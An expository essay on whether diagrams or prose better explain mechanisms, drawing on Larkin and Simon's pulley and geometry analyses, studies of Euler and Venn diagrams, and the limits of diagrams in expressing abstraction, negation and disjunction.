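# When diagrams outperform prose for explaining mechanisms

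## What counts as a mechanism, a diagram and a text?

A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and the causal steps by which those parts produce an outcome. Examples include how brakes slow wheels, how cells make proteins, and how an artificial neural network gets from a question to an answer. People can explain a mechanism by drawing it, describing it in prose, telling it as a story, or combining these. Psychologists have compared such formats since the 1980s, mostly in explanations of machines and living things. Philosophers of science have tried to work out what such explanations must contain. More recently, researchers who study the insides of AI systems have had to choose a format for explaining mechanisms that nobody can see.

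### Mechanisms and their explanations

Philosophers have defined "mechanism" in several ways. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, defined it as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, it is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and how these fit together. Each definition excludes cases one might want to keep. The first excludes a chain of events that happened only once, because it is not regular, and the second excludes the process by which a disease destroys a joint, because it serves no function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a "minimal" definition, now widely adopted, that drops both conditions and requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some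 phenomenon.

This definition is loose, but it excludes correlations. It also excludes bare sequences, since Wednesday follows Tuesday without Tuesday causing it, and objects like a jigsaw puzzle, whose arranged parts do nothing to one another. A mechanism need not run in a straight line from start to finish. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give an example from the way cells extract energy from food. When a compound called acetyl-CoA builds up faster than the cell can use it, the surplus inhibits an enzyme earlier in the chain that produced it.

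An explanation of a mechanism has to identify the parts, show which of them act on which, and give the order of events. The philosopher James Woodward's 2002 definition also requires that a model of a mechanism let people see how the overall result would change if someone altered a component or its input. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, shows why this matters with the example of a car that is overheating and has oil in its coolant. The head gasket, a seal between two parts of the engine, has deformed and is letting the two liquids mix. Flushing the cooling system removes the oil only temporarily, because the gasket keeps letting more in. Replacing the gasket stops the leak. A driver who knows only that oily coolant and overheating occur together has no basis for choosing between the two repairs.

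Bechtel and Abrahamsen also distinguish a mechanism from an explanation of it. Most biological mechanisms were running long before scientists found them. People explain a mechanism through a representation, such as a drawing, a description, an equation or a scale model. Two correct representations of the same mechanism can therefore differ a good deal in what a reader learns from them.

### One brake in four formats

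The drum brake of a car is a simple example with only five steps. The driver presses the pedal. Pressure rises in the fluid in a tube leading to the wheel. The fluid pushes two small pistons outward. The pistons push two curved pieces, the brake shoes, against the inside of a drum that turns with the wheel. Friction between the shoes and the drum slows the wheel.

A diagram of this mechanism can be a cutaway drawing. A large circle represents the drum. Two thick curved shoes lie just inside it, one on each side, and between them sits a small cylinder with a piston at either end. A tube runs from the cylinder up to a fluid reservoir. The drawing is static, but a reader can see that each shoe lies between a piston and the drum, so a piston moving outward must push a shoe ahead of it.

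A node-link diagram consists of labelled points or boxes (nodes) joined by lines or arrows (links, also called edges). For the brake it could be a single row:

pedal pressed → fluid pressure rises → pistons move outward → shoes press on drum → wheel slows

This diagram is also a causal graph, because every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. It no longer shows the shapes of the parts, and arranging the boxes in a column or a ring would not change its meaning.

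Expository text is prose organised by facts and relations, without characters or plot:

> When the driver presses the pedal, pressure rises in the fluid that fills the tube to the wheel. The fluid pushes two small pistons outward, and each piston pushes a curved shoe against the inside of the drum. Friction between the shoes and the drum slows the drum and the wheel that turns with it.

Narrative is prose organised as a sequence of events in time, usually with agents who have goals:

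> Ana was late, and she didn't see the deer until it was in the road. She stamped on the pedal. Fluid surged down the tubes towards the wheels and forced the little pistons apart, and the shoes jammed against the spinning drums. The car slowed, then stopped. The deer looked at her and walked off into the trees.

These formats overlap. Exposition of a process follows the order of events, as a story does, and the story mainly adds a person with a reason to brake. Prose can also describe a brake's structure in full without explaining how the brake works. Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, wrote two descriptions of a car brake to make this contrast. Their structural description gives the location of each part and relies on forms of "to be". Their functional description follows the fluid through the system, using verbs of motion and causation.

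Drawings divide in the same way, largely according to whether they have arrows. Heiser and Tversky gave 67 Stanford students a drawing of a brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system, with or without arrows, and had them describe the system. Students who saw arrows wrote on average 2.24 statements about how the system works, against 1.26 from students who saw none. They also wrote fewer statements about layout, 0.52 against 1.65. In a second experiment, other students read one of the descriptions and sketched the device. Of the 93 who read a functional description, 62 drew arrows, compared with 16 of the 103 who read a structural one. The usual textbook drawing of a brake is thus a mixture, since it shows the layout by position on the page and the order of events by a convention, the arrows that mark the movement of the fluid.

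### Where a thing sits on the page

In a pictorial diagram, position on the page corresponds to position in the world. Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, calls such diagrams iconic displays and contrasts them with relational displays, in which space represents something that has no location, such as a person's income or rank. The correspondence can be rough, as in the many subway maps that preserve the connections between stations but distort the distances. Some displays combine the two, such as a weather map with air pressure drawn over the coastline.

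Even so, nearness in a pictorial diagram usually carries information. Hegarty explains that this helps because objects exert forces on the objects they touch, so the parts a reader needs to consider together tend to be side by side in the drawing. In the cutaway of the brake, the piston is next to the shoe it pushes.

Node-link diagrams offer no such guarantee, because their layout depends on the person or software that drew them. A convention can give position a meaning, for instance when time runs from left to right or the head of a company goes at the top, but readers have to know which convention applies, and often there is none. In *How Visual Displays Affect Cognitive Processing*, McCrudden and Rapp (2015) charted the kinds of inference that different displays support. They left out concept maps, which are boxes joined by labelled lines, on the grounds that the links establish the relations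 between ideas and the spatial arrangement mostly does not.

Readers look for meaning in a diagram's layout even when none is intended. In *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, McGrath and colleagues (1997) showed 80 graduate students the same social network in different layouts, with each student seeing three of the five. The students' perception of the network's structure changed with the layout. For example, people seemed more prominent when their nodes were near the centre. *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (2024), a study of how people read network visualisations, reports that one participant wondered whether the white space between nodes meant that they were less relevant to each other. Participants still agreed that node-link diagrams were the easiest of the designs to understand, so a diagram can evidently feel easy to readers who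 are unsure what its spacing means.

For this reason, evidence about pictorial diagrams does not automatically apply to node-link diagrams. Many of the well-known experiments on diagrams of mechanisms used brakes, pumps and pulleys. Readers of those drawings could use what they knew from a lifetime with physical objects, such as that solid things do not pass through each other and that a taut rope pulls on whatever hangs from it. Boxes and arrows do not evoke that knowledge. McGrath and Blythe make a related point about social networks, which, unlike pulleys, people can see only in a representation. Some advantages should carry over, since both kinds of diagram keep information on the page and let readers look straight at one part of it. Experiments on node-link diagrams are needed to establish how much carries over.

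### Same information, different effort

A fair comparison of formats also has to control for what each version contains. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines useful terms for this. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. Larkin and Simon call information laid out as a single sequence of statements a sentential representation, which includes both the exposition and the story. Their central claim is that a diagram and a sentential representation can hold the same information but take very different amounts of work to use.

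Hegarty illustrates the difference with a table and a line chart of San Francisco's population from 1860 to 2000. The chart shows at a glance that the population grew along a nearly straight line until 1930. To find this in the table, a reader has to subtract each figure from the next, remember the results and notice that they are about equal. The table is better for finding the exact figure for 1900. The two are nearly informationally equivalent, but they are not computationally equivalent. Larkin and Simon concede that "quick" and "easy" are not precise terms. What counts as quick or easy depends on the reader's skill with tables and charts as well as on the page.

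The four versions of the brake fail even the weaker test. The drawing shows that the shoes are curved and that the two pistons share a cylinder, which no one could infer from the row of boxes. The paragraph mentions friction, which the drawing does not show, and only the story mentions a deer. If readers of the drawing then did better on a quiz, it might be only because the drawing contained more of the answers.

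### What readers have to do, and how much a format helps

Quizzes also differ in what readers have to do. A retention test checks whether readers remember what an explanation said, for example by having them list the steps of braking once the page is gone. If they still have the page, readers may only need to find a fact, such as what pushes the shoes. Readers may also have to predict what the wheel will do if the pistons stick, intervene by choosing which part to change in a car that takes too long to stop, or find an error, such as a statement that the shoes push the pistons.

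A transfer test checks whether readers can use an explanation to solve a new problem. In the classic case, readers have to find a fault, such as why the brake pedal sinks to the floor and the car keeps rolling, when the explanation never mentioned leaks. Prediction and intervention questions also count as transfer if the explanation did not already give the answer.

We have no strong reason to expect one format to work best for all of these tasks. An orderly layout should help a reader find a fact, while a memorable chain of events may be more useful to someone who has to recall the steps a week later. Even prediction and fault-finding differ, because prediction follows causes forward and fault-finding works back from a symptom. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe experiments from 1992 in which Hegarty found that people had considerably more difficulty reasoning backwards through simple pulley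 systems than forwards.

Researchers usually report the advantage of one format over another as an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. In the arrow experiment, students who saw arrows wrote on average 0.98 more statements about how the device works than students who did not, and the standard deviation within the groups was about 1.2, so d is roughly 0.8. If the scores followed a bell curve, which counts this small do only loosely, the average student in the arrow group would have outscored nearly four in five of the students who saw no arrows. With a d of 0.2, the figure would be 58%, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Some papers report g, which is d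 with a correction for small samples.

Researchers can use effect sizes to compare results from a ten-question quiz and a fifty-question one, but the two quizzes may still measure different things. A study may find a large effect on retention and none on transfer.

### Features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, usually in layers, with connections whose strengths come from training. Single units often have no clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that they treat as having one meaning, such as a pattern that appears whenever a text mentions rain. A circuit is the subset of the network's internal parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. Circuits fit the definition of a mechanism quite well, because features serve as the parts, the layers give an order of events, and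 researchers can suppress a feature and observe what happens to the output. But a feature has no shape, so nobody can draw a cutaway of one. Circuits can still be explained with prose, stories and node-link diagrams, such as attribution graphs, but the experiments with pumps and pulleys provide only indirect evidence about these formats.

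## Why can a diagram be easier to reason from than sentences with the same content?

If a drawing and a paragraph contain the same information, any difference in how easily people reason from them must come from how people use them. Larkin and Simon therefore count the reader's procedures as part of the representation. The data are on the page, and the procedures for drawing conclusions from them are if-then rules in the reader's memory. For example, if a single rope holds up a weight, the pull in the rope equals the weight. The reader also needs a way to decide where to look next, because nobody takes in a whole page at once.

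To apply a rule, a reader searches the page for the facts the rule requires, recognises that they fit it, and infers a new fact. Larkin and Simon argue that format mostly affects search and recognition. Once the reader has found the right facts and seen that they fit, the inference is much the same whether the facts came from a sentence or a drawing.

A diagram arranges facts on a plane, so several facts can share one location, and a reader who looks there finds them all at once. Each location can also have any number of neighbours. Statements in a text follow a single sequence, so each is next to only the ones before and after it.

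### The pulley problem

Larkin and Simon's first example has two weights, W1 and W2, and three pulleys, A, B and C. One rope runs over pulley A, with W1 on the left end and W2 on the right. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up W2. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing moves. If W1 weighs 1, how much does W2 weigh?

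Most people will want a sketch by now. In this one, the small letters name stretches of rope:

```
    =======================  ceiling
             |t       |z
          (--B--)     |
         x|     |y    |
        (-A-)   |     |
       p|   |q  (--C--)
        |   |      |s
      [W1]  |      |
           [---W2---]
```

The solution needs four rules:

- A rope that holds up a weight by itself carries that weight.
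- The two sides of a rope that passes over or under a pulley carry the same load.
- A rope that supports a pulley, or hangs from one, carries the sum of the loads on the pulley's two sides.
- A weight that hangs from two ropes and no others equals the sum of their loads.

To estimate how much work the sentence version takes, Larkin and Simon rewrote the problem as a list of 25 simple statements, such as "W1 hangs from p". They then had to assume an order in which a reader searches the list. Their imaginary reader starts at the top and checks one item at a time. After each inference, the reader looks through the newly inferred facts, most recent first, then resumes at the start of the last sentence that supplied a useful fact. If a rule requires that something be absent, such as another rope, the reader checks every item on the list.

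| Step | Inference | Items checked in the list | Possible false start with the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1 hangs from p alone, so p carries 1 | 25 | None |
| 2 | p and q are two sides of one rope, so q carries 1 | 7 | Trying to work out x before q |
| 3 | x holds up pulley A, so x carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 | Trying to work out W2 before s |
| 4 | x and y are two sides of one rope, so y carries 2 | 19 | None |
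| 5 | y and z are two sides of one rope, so z carries 2 | 14 | Trying to work out s before z |
| 6 | s hangs from pulley C, so s carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 | None |
| 7 | W2 hangs from q and s alone, so it weighs 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 | None |
| Total | | 138 | |

None of the seven inferences is hard, but someone working from the list has to remember the latest numbers while looking for the statement that connects them to the next rope. Steps 1 and 7 require the most checks, 56 of the 138 between them, because their rules require that no other rope holds the weight. By step 7 the list has grown to 31 items, and the reader goes through all of them.

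With the diagram, the same reader starts at W1, sees one rope, and follows it. The reader never has more than two neighbouring places to try next. At three of the steps the reader can make a false start, but each one fails at once because a number is missing. Larkin and Simon give no total for the diagram. They treat shifting attention to a neighbouring place as easy, so little work remains beyond the seven inferences.

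The diagram also saves the reader from matching names. In the list, the reader can tell that the weight on q and the weight on s are the same object only from the label "W2". In the sketch, both ropes are attached to one box, so a reader could erase every letter and still get 5.

### Angles that the text never mentions

Unlike the pulley problem, Larkin and Simon's second example, from school geometry, does not mention every part in its wording. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and cross each other between the parallels. One of them halves the segment of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles these lines form are congruent, meaning they have the same shape and size.

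A short proof shows that the two triangles are congruent because they have one matching side and two matching angles. The matching sides are the two halves of the bisected segment. The angles where the lines cross are equal because they are opposite each other. The angles at the far ends of the two halves are equal because they are "alternate interior angles", which lie between the parallels on opposite sides of a line that crosses them.

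However, the problem never mentions an angle, and it mentions the triangles only when it asks for the proof. The theorems are all about angles, sides and triangles, so somebody working from the sentences alone has to derive these before any theorem applies. Larkin and Simon wrote a computer program to do this, and most of its work went into establishing what was in the figure. The program began with 15 items. Its rules for finding points, line segments, angles and triangles added 78 more in 41 steps, and the geometry proper then took five steps and added 10.

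When someone draws the four lines, the crossing points, angles and triangles appear on the paper whether or not the person was thinking about them. Larkin and Simon assume that people can see these features with almost no effort. They consider this help with recognition the most important advantage of diagrams, ahead of reducing search.

They estimate those savings as well. Their list for this problem has about 48 items, so finding one takes 48/2 = 24 checks on average. If a rule refers to N items, and these lie in n places in the diagram, the costs are:

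sentences: N × 24 checks

diagram: n × 24 checks

The diagram takes less searching because a reader who has found the right place can get the other facts there without looking further. Most of the rules involve about ten items in one or two places, so applying one would take about 240 checks with the list and 24 or 48 with the diagram. The congruence rule covers four places, but the diagram still requires fewer checks. Larkin and Simon think the actual advantage is larger, because people can look for two or three things at once and can often guess where the second place is from the position of the first.

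The geometrical inferences are the same in both versions. Better rules can shorten the reasoning in either format. For example, a person who knows that the pull is equal all along an ideal rope does not need to derive this from Newton's third law for each small piece.

### Diagrams of things that have no location

Diagrams of pulleys and triangles may work only because they copy the positions of these things in space. Larkin and Simon test this idea with three diagrams of things that have no position in space.

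In a graph of supply and demand, height stands for price and distance to the right stands for quantity. The demand line slopes down, the supply line slopes up, and the market settles where they cross. If the government taxes manufacturers k dollars per unit, sellers want k dollars more for any given quantity, so the supply line moves up by k. Anyone looking at the graph can see that the new crossing point is further left and higher, but by less than k. The price therefore rises by less than the tax, and people buy less.

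Larkin and Simon leave the algebra to the reader. For straight lines, suppose demand is P = a − bQ and supply is P = c + dQ, where P is the price and Q is the quantity. The lines cross at Q = (a − c)/(b + d). The tax raises c by k, so the quantity falls by k/(b + d) and the price rises by bk/(b + d), which is less than k because b is less than b + d. A flatter demand line has a smaller b, so the price rises less and the quantity falls more. A reader can also see all of this on the graph by imagining the demand line tilting.

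The second example is the force diagram from elementary physics. For an engine pulling two railway cars, students draw a separate diagram for each car, with an arrow for every force acting on it. Each diagram contains what the student needs for one equation. If the forward arrow is longer than the backward one, the car must be speeding up, so students can quickly check their drawing. In the third example, lines on a graph represent the possible energies of a hydrogen atom in a magnetic field. The vertical gap between two lines is the energy the atom releases when it drops from one to the other, so a reader can compare two drops by eye.

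These diagrams work without copying a physical layout, but position or length still has a fixed meaning in all of them. In many node-link diagrams, neither has a fixed meaning, but the diagrams still group related information because arrows connect each box directly to its causes and effects. Larkin and Simon modelled the pulley diagram with this kind of structure, using thirteen places and a line between any two that appear in the same fact. Their argument about search therefore applies quite directly to causal graphs, but the one about recognition applies less well because it relies on angles, slopes and distances that a row of boxes does not have.

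Larkin and Simon also limit their claim, which is why their title includes "sometimes". A diagram can group the facts that a reader will use together, but its author may not have grouped them that way. Physics novices often put the force on one car into the diagram of the other, so neither diagram has the right forces for its equation. Readers may also easily notice things in a drawing that are irrelevant to the problem. A diagram helps only people who know the rules for using it. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon reply that a student who cannot make physical inferences from a diagram will find it largely useless.

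### What the counts can support

The 138 checks describe how a model solves the problem, and people need not solve it the same way. Everyone Larkin and Simon watched try the pulley problem drew a sketch, so they never observed anyone solving it from sentences alone. They knew this, and set aside translation between formats in order to compare the formats themselves. In practice, the disadvantage of a text may often be only the time it takes to draw a picture from it.

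The total also depends on the assumptions about attention. A reader would search far less after writing down which statements mention which rope, or if the text followed the load from rope to rope in the order of the solution. Paragraphs and headings in ordinary prose also reduce searching somewhat. The model explains well why a list becomes laborious, particularly a long one whose related facts lie far apart. But it has no rate for converting checks into seconds or into glances at a diagram, so it does not predict how much faster a person would be with the drawing.

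Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces the ideas behind the model to the "imagery debate" of the 1970s, in which psychologists argued over whether people think with anything like pictures. Several experimental results started the debate. The most famous came from a study published in 1971, in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of solid objects and asked whether one object was a rotated copy of the other. The time people took to say yes rose in proportion to the angle between the two, as if they were turning an image in their heads at a steady speed. Critics replied that "mental image" was a confused notion borrowed from pictures on paper.

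Simon proposed that the form of a representation consists in what one can do quickly with it. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, written nine years before his paper with Larkin, he distinguished informational from computational equivalence and measured the second by the amount of computation required. He also allowed a looser version of computational equivalence, in which everything may take longer by the same constant factor. Otherwise, a slow computer and a fast one running the same program would count as using different representations.

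His example is a rectangle ABCD that is twice as wide as it is high. The line EF joins the midpoints of the two long sides, and the diagonal AC runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. To find out whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle, one could draw the figure and look. One could also prove that they do from the axioms of geometry, which is laborious, or use coordinates. If the rectangle is 2 wide and 1 high, with its bottom left corner at (0, 0), EF is the line x = 1 and AC is y = 1 − x/2, so they meet at (1, ½).

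Simon also tried harder versions on people who had only the verbal description and had to imagine the figure. He had them add a line from B to F, which crosses the diagonal at H and has its midpoint at J. Most could tell that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half could tell that HF is exactly twice as long. The trials were informal, and he doesn't say how many people took part, but they suggest that paper helps partly because an imagined figure holds only a modest amount of detail.

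Waszek thinks that Simon's definition works for representations in the mind, which psychologists can study only through what people do and how long they take. He finds it odd for diagrams on paper, and gives the example of a university that shelves its student files by number. Finding a file by name means going through all of them. If the archivists make an alphabetical index but leave the shelves as they are, the office upstairs can get files by name quickly, and on Simon's definition the archive now has an alphabetical representation. By the same reasoning, a diagram and a table that make the same steps quick count as one representation. A single geometrical figure counts as two representations when a novice and an expert use it, because the expert spots alternate interior angles at a glance and the novice has to work them out.

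Waszek concludes that Larkin and Simon compared particular ways of using a diagram and a text, rather than the diagram and the text themselves. Their model of the pulley diagram covers one use, moving from a part to the parts attached to it, which a table of connections would support just as well. People can also use the sketch to notice a symmetry or find the lowest weight, but the model leaves these uses out. Waszek is also uneasy about the geometry example, in which the program finds the angles and triangles through a long computation, and Larkin and Simon then credit the diagram with the results without counting that work. He allows that this makes sense if people really do see the angles and triangles with little effort, but the program cannot establish that they do.

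These objections count against any general law that diagrams are more efficient than sentences. They don't rule out the narrower, experimentally testable claim that people reason more easily from a page that puts the facts for each step together and lets them see what they would otherwise have to work out.

### Tests with people

Cheng (2016), in *What Constitutes An Effective Representation*, reports that an empirical study of the pulley problem found a six-fold benefit for diagrams over sentences. The same figure appears in the title of an earlier paper, *Why Diagrams Are (Sometimes) Six Times Easier than Words* (Cheng, 2004), whose subtitle refers to "benefits beyond locational indexing". If diagrams have such benefits, the ease of finding facts by their position explains only part of their advantage. The six-fold figure cannot confirm the model's arithmetic, because Larkin and Simon gave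 no total for the diagram to compare with the 138.

Casner and Larkin (1989), in *Cognitive Efficiency Considerations for Good Graphic Design*, tried to separate the savings in search from the savings in calculation. They asked employees of a research centre in Pittsburgh to book two connecting flights to Mexico City. Both flights had to have seats available, with a wait of at most four hours between them and a total price of at most $500. Each person solved ten such problems with each of four displays. The first was an ordinary timetable. The second drew each flight as a box along a time axis, so that people could judge the wait from the gap between two boxes and ignore any flight that left too early. The third added shading to mark full flights, and the fourth also used the height of each box to show the price.

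The seven people whose data Casner and Larkin analysed took on average 19.3 seconds with the timetable, 10.1 with the time axis, 7.2 with shading and 7.4 with heights. Turning times into distances nearly halved the average time, but it made both the search and the subtraction easier, so the averages alone don't show how much each contributed. The effect of shading is more informative. In a simulation, skipping the shaded boxes cut the number of search steps to between about a half and three quarters of the original number, depending on the search strategy. People's average time fell to 71% of what it was with the time axis alone. That fits the search account, though shading also spared people from reading whether each flight had seats.

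Casner and Larkin had predicted that the heights would also help, but the heights made no detectable difference. Perhaps adding two prices was already about as easy as comparing two boxes. With only seven people, the study could have missed a small benefit. Its baseline was a table, which already arranges facts by row and column, so the study tested the proposed causes of the advantage more than it tested diagrams against prose.

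Other studies confirm that the advantage depends on the task. Casner (1989), in *A Cognitive Approach to the Design of Information Graphics*, cites a survey of 29 experiments in which graphics beat tables for some tasks and made no difference, or did worse, for others. He explains the pattern with a nineteenth-century French railway timetable, a graph with hours along one axis, cities along the other, and a slanting line for each train. For finding when a train leaves, a table would work at least as well, because it gives the exact minute. The graph helps someone planning a journey from Paris to Lyon with a change of trains, who can look for a line that starts to the right of where another ends and read the wait from the gap between them. It also shows speed, since faster trains have steeper lines, while the table lacks the distances needed to calculate it. Both versions would be cumbersome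 for someone who only wants to know which cities are connected, so Casner recommends a plain map for that task, with lines joining the cities and no times.

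## What do diagrams struggle to express?

Diagrams struggle to leave details unspecified. A mechanic can write that a brake has two shoes without mentioning their size, but anyone who draws the brake has to give the shoes some length, curve and distance from the drum, even if nobody has measured them. Bishop Berkeley noticed in the eighteenth century that the word "triangle" covers every triangle, while a triangle on paper has to be equilateral, isosceles or scalene.

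Stenning and Oberlander built a theory on this observation in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (1992) and published a fuller version in 1995. They call the degree to which a system of representation forces its users to supply certain kinds of information its "specificity". In the most specific systems, each diagram fits exactly one state of affairs. English is far less specific, since "the shoe is near the drum" fits countless arrangements. Most real diagrams fall in between, because people add conventions that let one drawing stand for several cases, though these conventions can't capture every possible set of cases.

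According to the theory, this restriction also makes diagrams easy to reason from. When a sentence fits many situations, a reader has to make sure that a conclusion holds in all of them, whereas a drawing that fits only one lets the reader check by looking. Larkin and Simon attributed the ease of diagrams to where the facts lie on the page. Stenning and Oberlander attribute it to the limits on what people can draw, so they expect diagrams to hinder people whenever a problem needs an abstraction that the drawing cannot express.

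### Free rides and unwanted commitments

Shimojima (2002), in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, finds both effects in a plain table of printers and their functions. A circle means that the printer has the function, and a blank means that it lacks it. Suppose printer A has only functions F1 and F3, printer B has only F3 and F4, and printer C has only F1, F3 and F6:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
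|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ○ | | ○ | | | |
| B | | | ○ | ○ | | |
| C | ○ | | ○ | | | ○ |

The person who filled in this table recorded one printer at a time, but the empty F2 column shows that no printer has function F2, and the full F3 column shows that every printer has F3. Shimojima calls this kind of conclusion a free ride. Writing down the premises also puts the conclusion on the page, so a reader can see it without deducing it.

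Suppose a shopper knows only that exactly two of the three printers have F1. The shopper can easily write this in a sentence, but can't draw a table of this kind that expresses only this fact. Drawing the table would require choosing which two printers get the circles and filling each of the 15 cells in the other columns with a circle or a blank. The sentence is true of 3 × 2¹⁵ = 98,304 different tables, and each includes claims the shopper has no grounds for. Shimojima calls this over-specificity. He traces it to the same source as the free rides, a cell-by-cell match between the table and the printers, but adds that over-specificity and free rides don't always occur together.

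Free rides arise when someone translates one representation into another. *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* (Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima, 2017) defines a broader notion, the "observational advantage", that requires no translation. When two representations have the same content, a fact is an observational advantage of the first if people can read it directly from the first but have to infer it from the second.

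Stapleton and colleagues applied the definition to Euler diagrams, in which closed curves, often circles, stand for sets. A circle inside another means that everything in the inner set is also in the outer one, and circles that don't overlap stand for sets with no members in common. They considered finite lists of statements that one set contains another or that two sets are the same. They proved that for any such list there is a single Euler diagram from which a reader can observe every consequence about the sets named in the list, while from the list itself a reader can observe only the statements already on it.

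The proof holds only for a single diagram. If one drawing shows that P and Q are the same set, and another shows that Q and R have no members in common, neither shows how P relates to R. The proof also doesn't account for the effort of reading or drawing the diagram. Stapleton and colleagues give an example in which observing a fact means picking out two awkwardly shaped regions, when a few short steps from the list would have been enough. To draw a diagram, someone who learns that P and Q both lie inside R, and that R lies inside P, must first realise that P and R are the same circle.

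*Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* (Blake, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these advantages help people. The study used statements about travellers, for example that everyone who visited Oman visited Denmark, everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany, and no one visited both Germany and Mali. In an Euler diagram of these facts, the Oman circle is inside the Germany circle and separate from the Mali circle, so you can see that no one visited both Oman and Mali.

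In the first study, 404 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions. Some had only the text, and the others also had an Euler diagram, a linear diagram (which shows sets as horizontal lines) or a Venn diagram. The second study compared text with diagrams alone. Euler and linear diagrams improved performance in both studies. Venn diagrams helped when they replaced the text, but not consistently when they were added to it. In a pilot with 30 people, the nine with only text answered 62% of questions correctly, and the 14 who also had Euler diagrams answered 94% correctly.

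The Venn result matters because Venn diagrams provided the same free rides as the other diagrams. In a Venn diagram, all the curves overlap regardless of the facts, and shading marks the regions that have no members. A reader therefore has to find the right region among many and remember what the shading means. At least 61 of the 150 people who dropped out of the first study were in the group with text and Venn diagrams, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient or able.

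### Abstraction and generality

A writer can leave a detail open in prose by using a vague word or saying nothing, but this is harder in a diagram that represents sets as circles. "Some A are B" is true if the circles for A and B partly overlap, if either lies inside the other, or if they coincide. A person who draws only one of these arrangements adds information that the sentence doesn't contain, but all four are a lot to keep track of. A second premise of the same kind brings the number of combinations to 16.

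Stenning and Oberlander describe a convention that avoids this. The diagram shows the arrangement with the most regions, here the partial overlap, and shading marks the region that must have a member. The unshaded regions may be empty, so one drawing covers all four cases. But readers have to learn what shading means, and the meaning varies. In the Venn diagrams that Blake and colleagues used, shading meant that a region had no members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the history of Euler and Venn diagrams as this kind of trade-off between expressive power and visual clarity.

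Node-link diagrams avoid much of the problem by using words. A box labelled "some fault in the hydraulics" doesn't specify a leak or a blockage, while a cutaway drawing would have to show one or the other. But the information is then all in the label, and the reader can no longer learn anything from the shapes of the parts.

Diagrams also struggle to express generality. A writer can use the word "every" to make a claim about all drum brakes, but a cutaway shows one brake with particular proportions. Geometry students have the same problem when they draw one triangle to prove something about all triangles. If the triangle happens to look isosceles, their proof must not rely on the two sides being equal. The usual remedy is a sentence such as "let ABC be any triangle", and a caption can do the same for a brake, but the reader still has to remember which features of the drawing are accidental.

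Euler diagrams express some general claims without a caption. A circle for people who went to Denmark stands for all of them, whether there are three or three million. On the reading that Stapleton and colleagues adopt, it could even stand for nobody, so showing that a set has members requires an extra mark, such as the crossed circles that the philosopher Charles Peirce introduced.

### Negation

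Diagrams have no way to deny a statement that is as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. If a drawing of a working brake shows no leak, the reader cannot tell whether the illustrator meant to deny a leak or never thought about one. Position can express a few denials. In an Euler diagram, two separate circles representing the visitors to two countries show that no one visited both, because readers of these diagrams know that circles without an overlap have no members in common.

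A more general method is to enclose part of a diagram in a mark that cancels it, as on a no-smoking sign. Peirce's existential graphs use a closed curve called a cut, which negates whatever is inside it. A line joining P and Q means that something is in both, and a cut around the whole graph means that nothing is. To express that everything in R is also in P, one has to draw a cut within a cut, which means "it is not the case that something is in R and not in P".

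One of the main advantages of a diagram is that people can read part of it and ignore the rest, as a passenger does when checking the line between two stations on a metro map. Stapleton and colleagues point out that people can no longer read an Euler diagram this way once its notation includes negation or disjunction. A cut, for example, negates whatever it surrounds. If a circle for P lies inside a circle for Q, and a cut surrounds them both, the diagram means that P is not part of Q. A reader who misses the cut will conclude the opposite. Readers therefore have to read the whole diagram before trusting any part of it, much as they do with a sentence.

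### Disjunction

The logicians Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy argued that pictures are good at showing many facts that are true at once but poor at showing disjunctions, which are statements that join possibilities with "or". A drawing of the brake can show a stuck piston or a worn shoe, but if it shows both, the reader will assume that the car has both faults. One can draw a separate picture for each possibility, but this soon requires many pictures.

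Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, thought that the right kind of diagram could make disjunctions easier. According to Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining situations that fit what they know, and they make mistakes because it is hard to keep several in mind. In one of the paper's problems, Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta (or both), and Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia (or both). Five situations fit. Four have Julia in Atlanta, because each man can then be in his named city or not. In the fifth she is elsewhere, so both men must be in their named cities. It follows that Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia.

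In one experiment, diagrams used a square box between two statements to mean inclusive "or" and a crossed circle to mean exclusive "or". The diagrams gave no benefit, with people drawing correct conclusions 28% of the time from diagrams and 32% from sentences. The symbols only replaced the word "or", so readers still had to work out the possibilities themselves.

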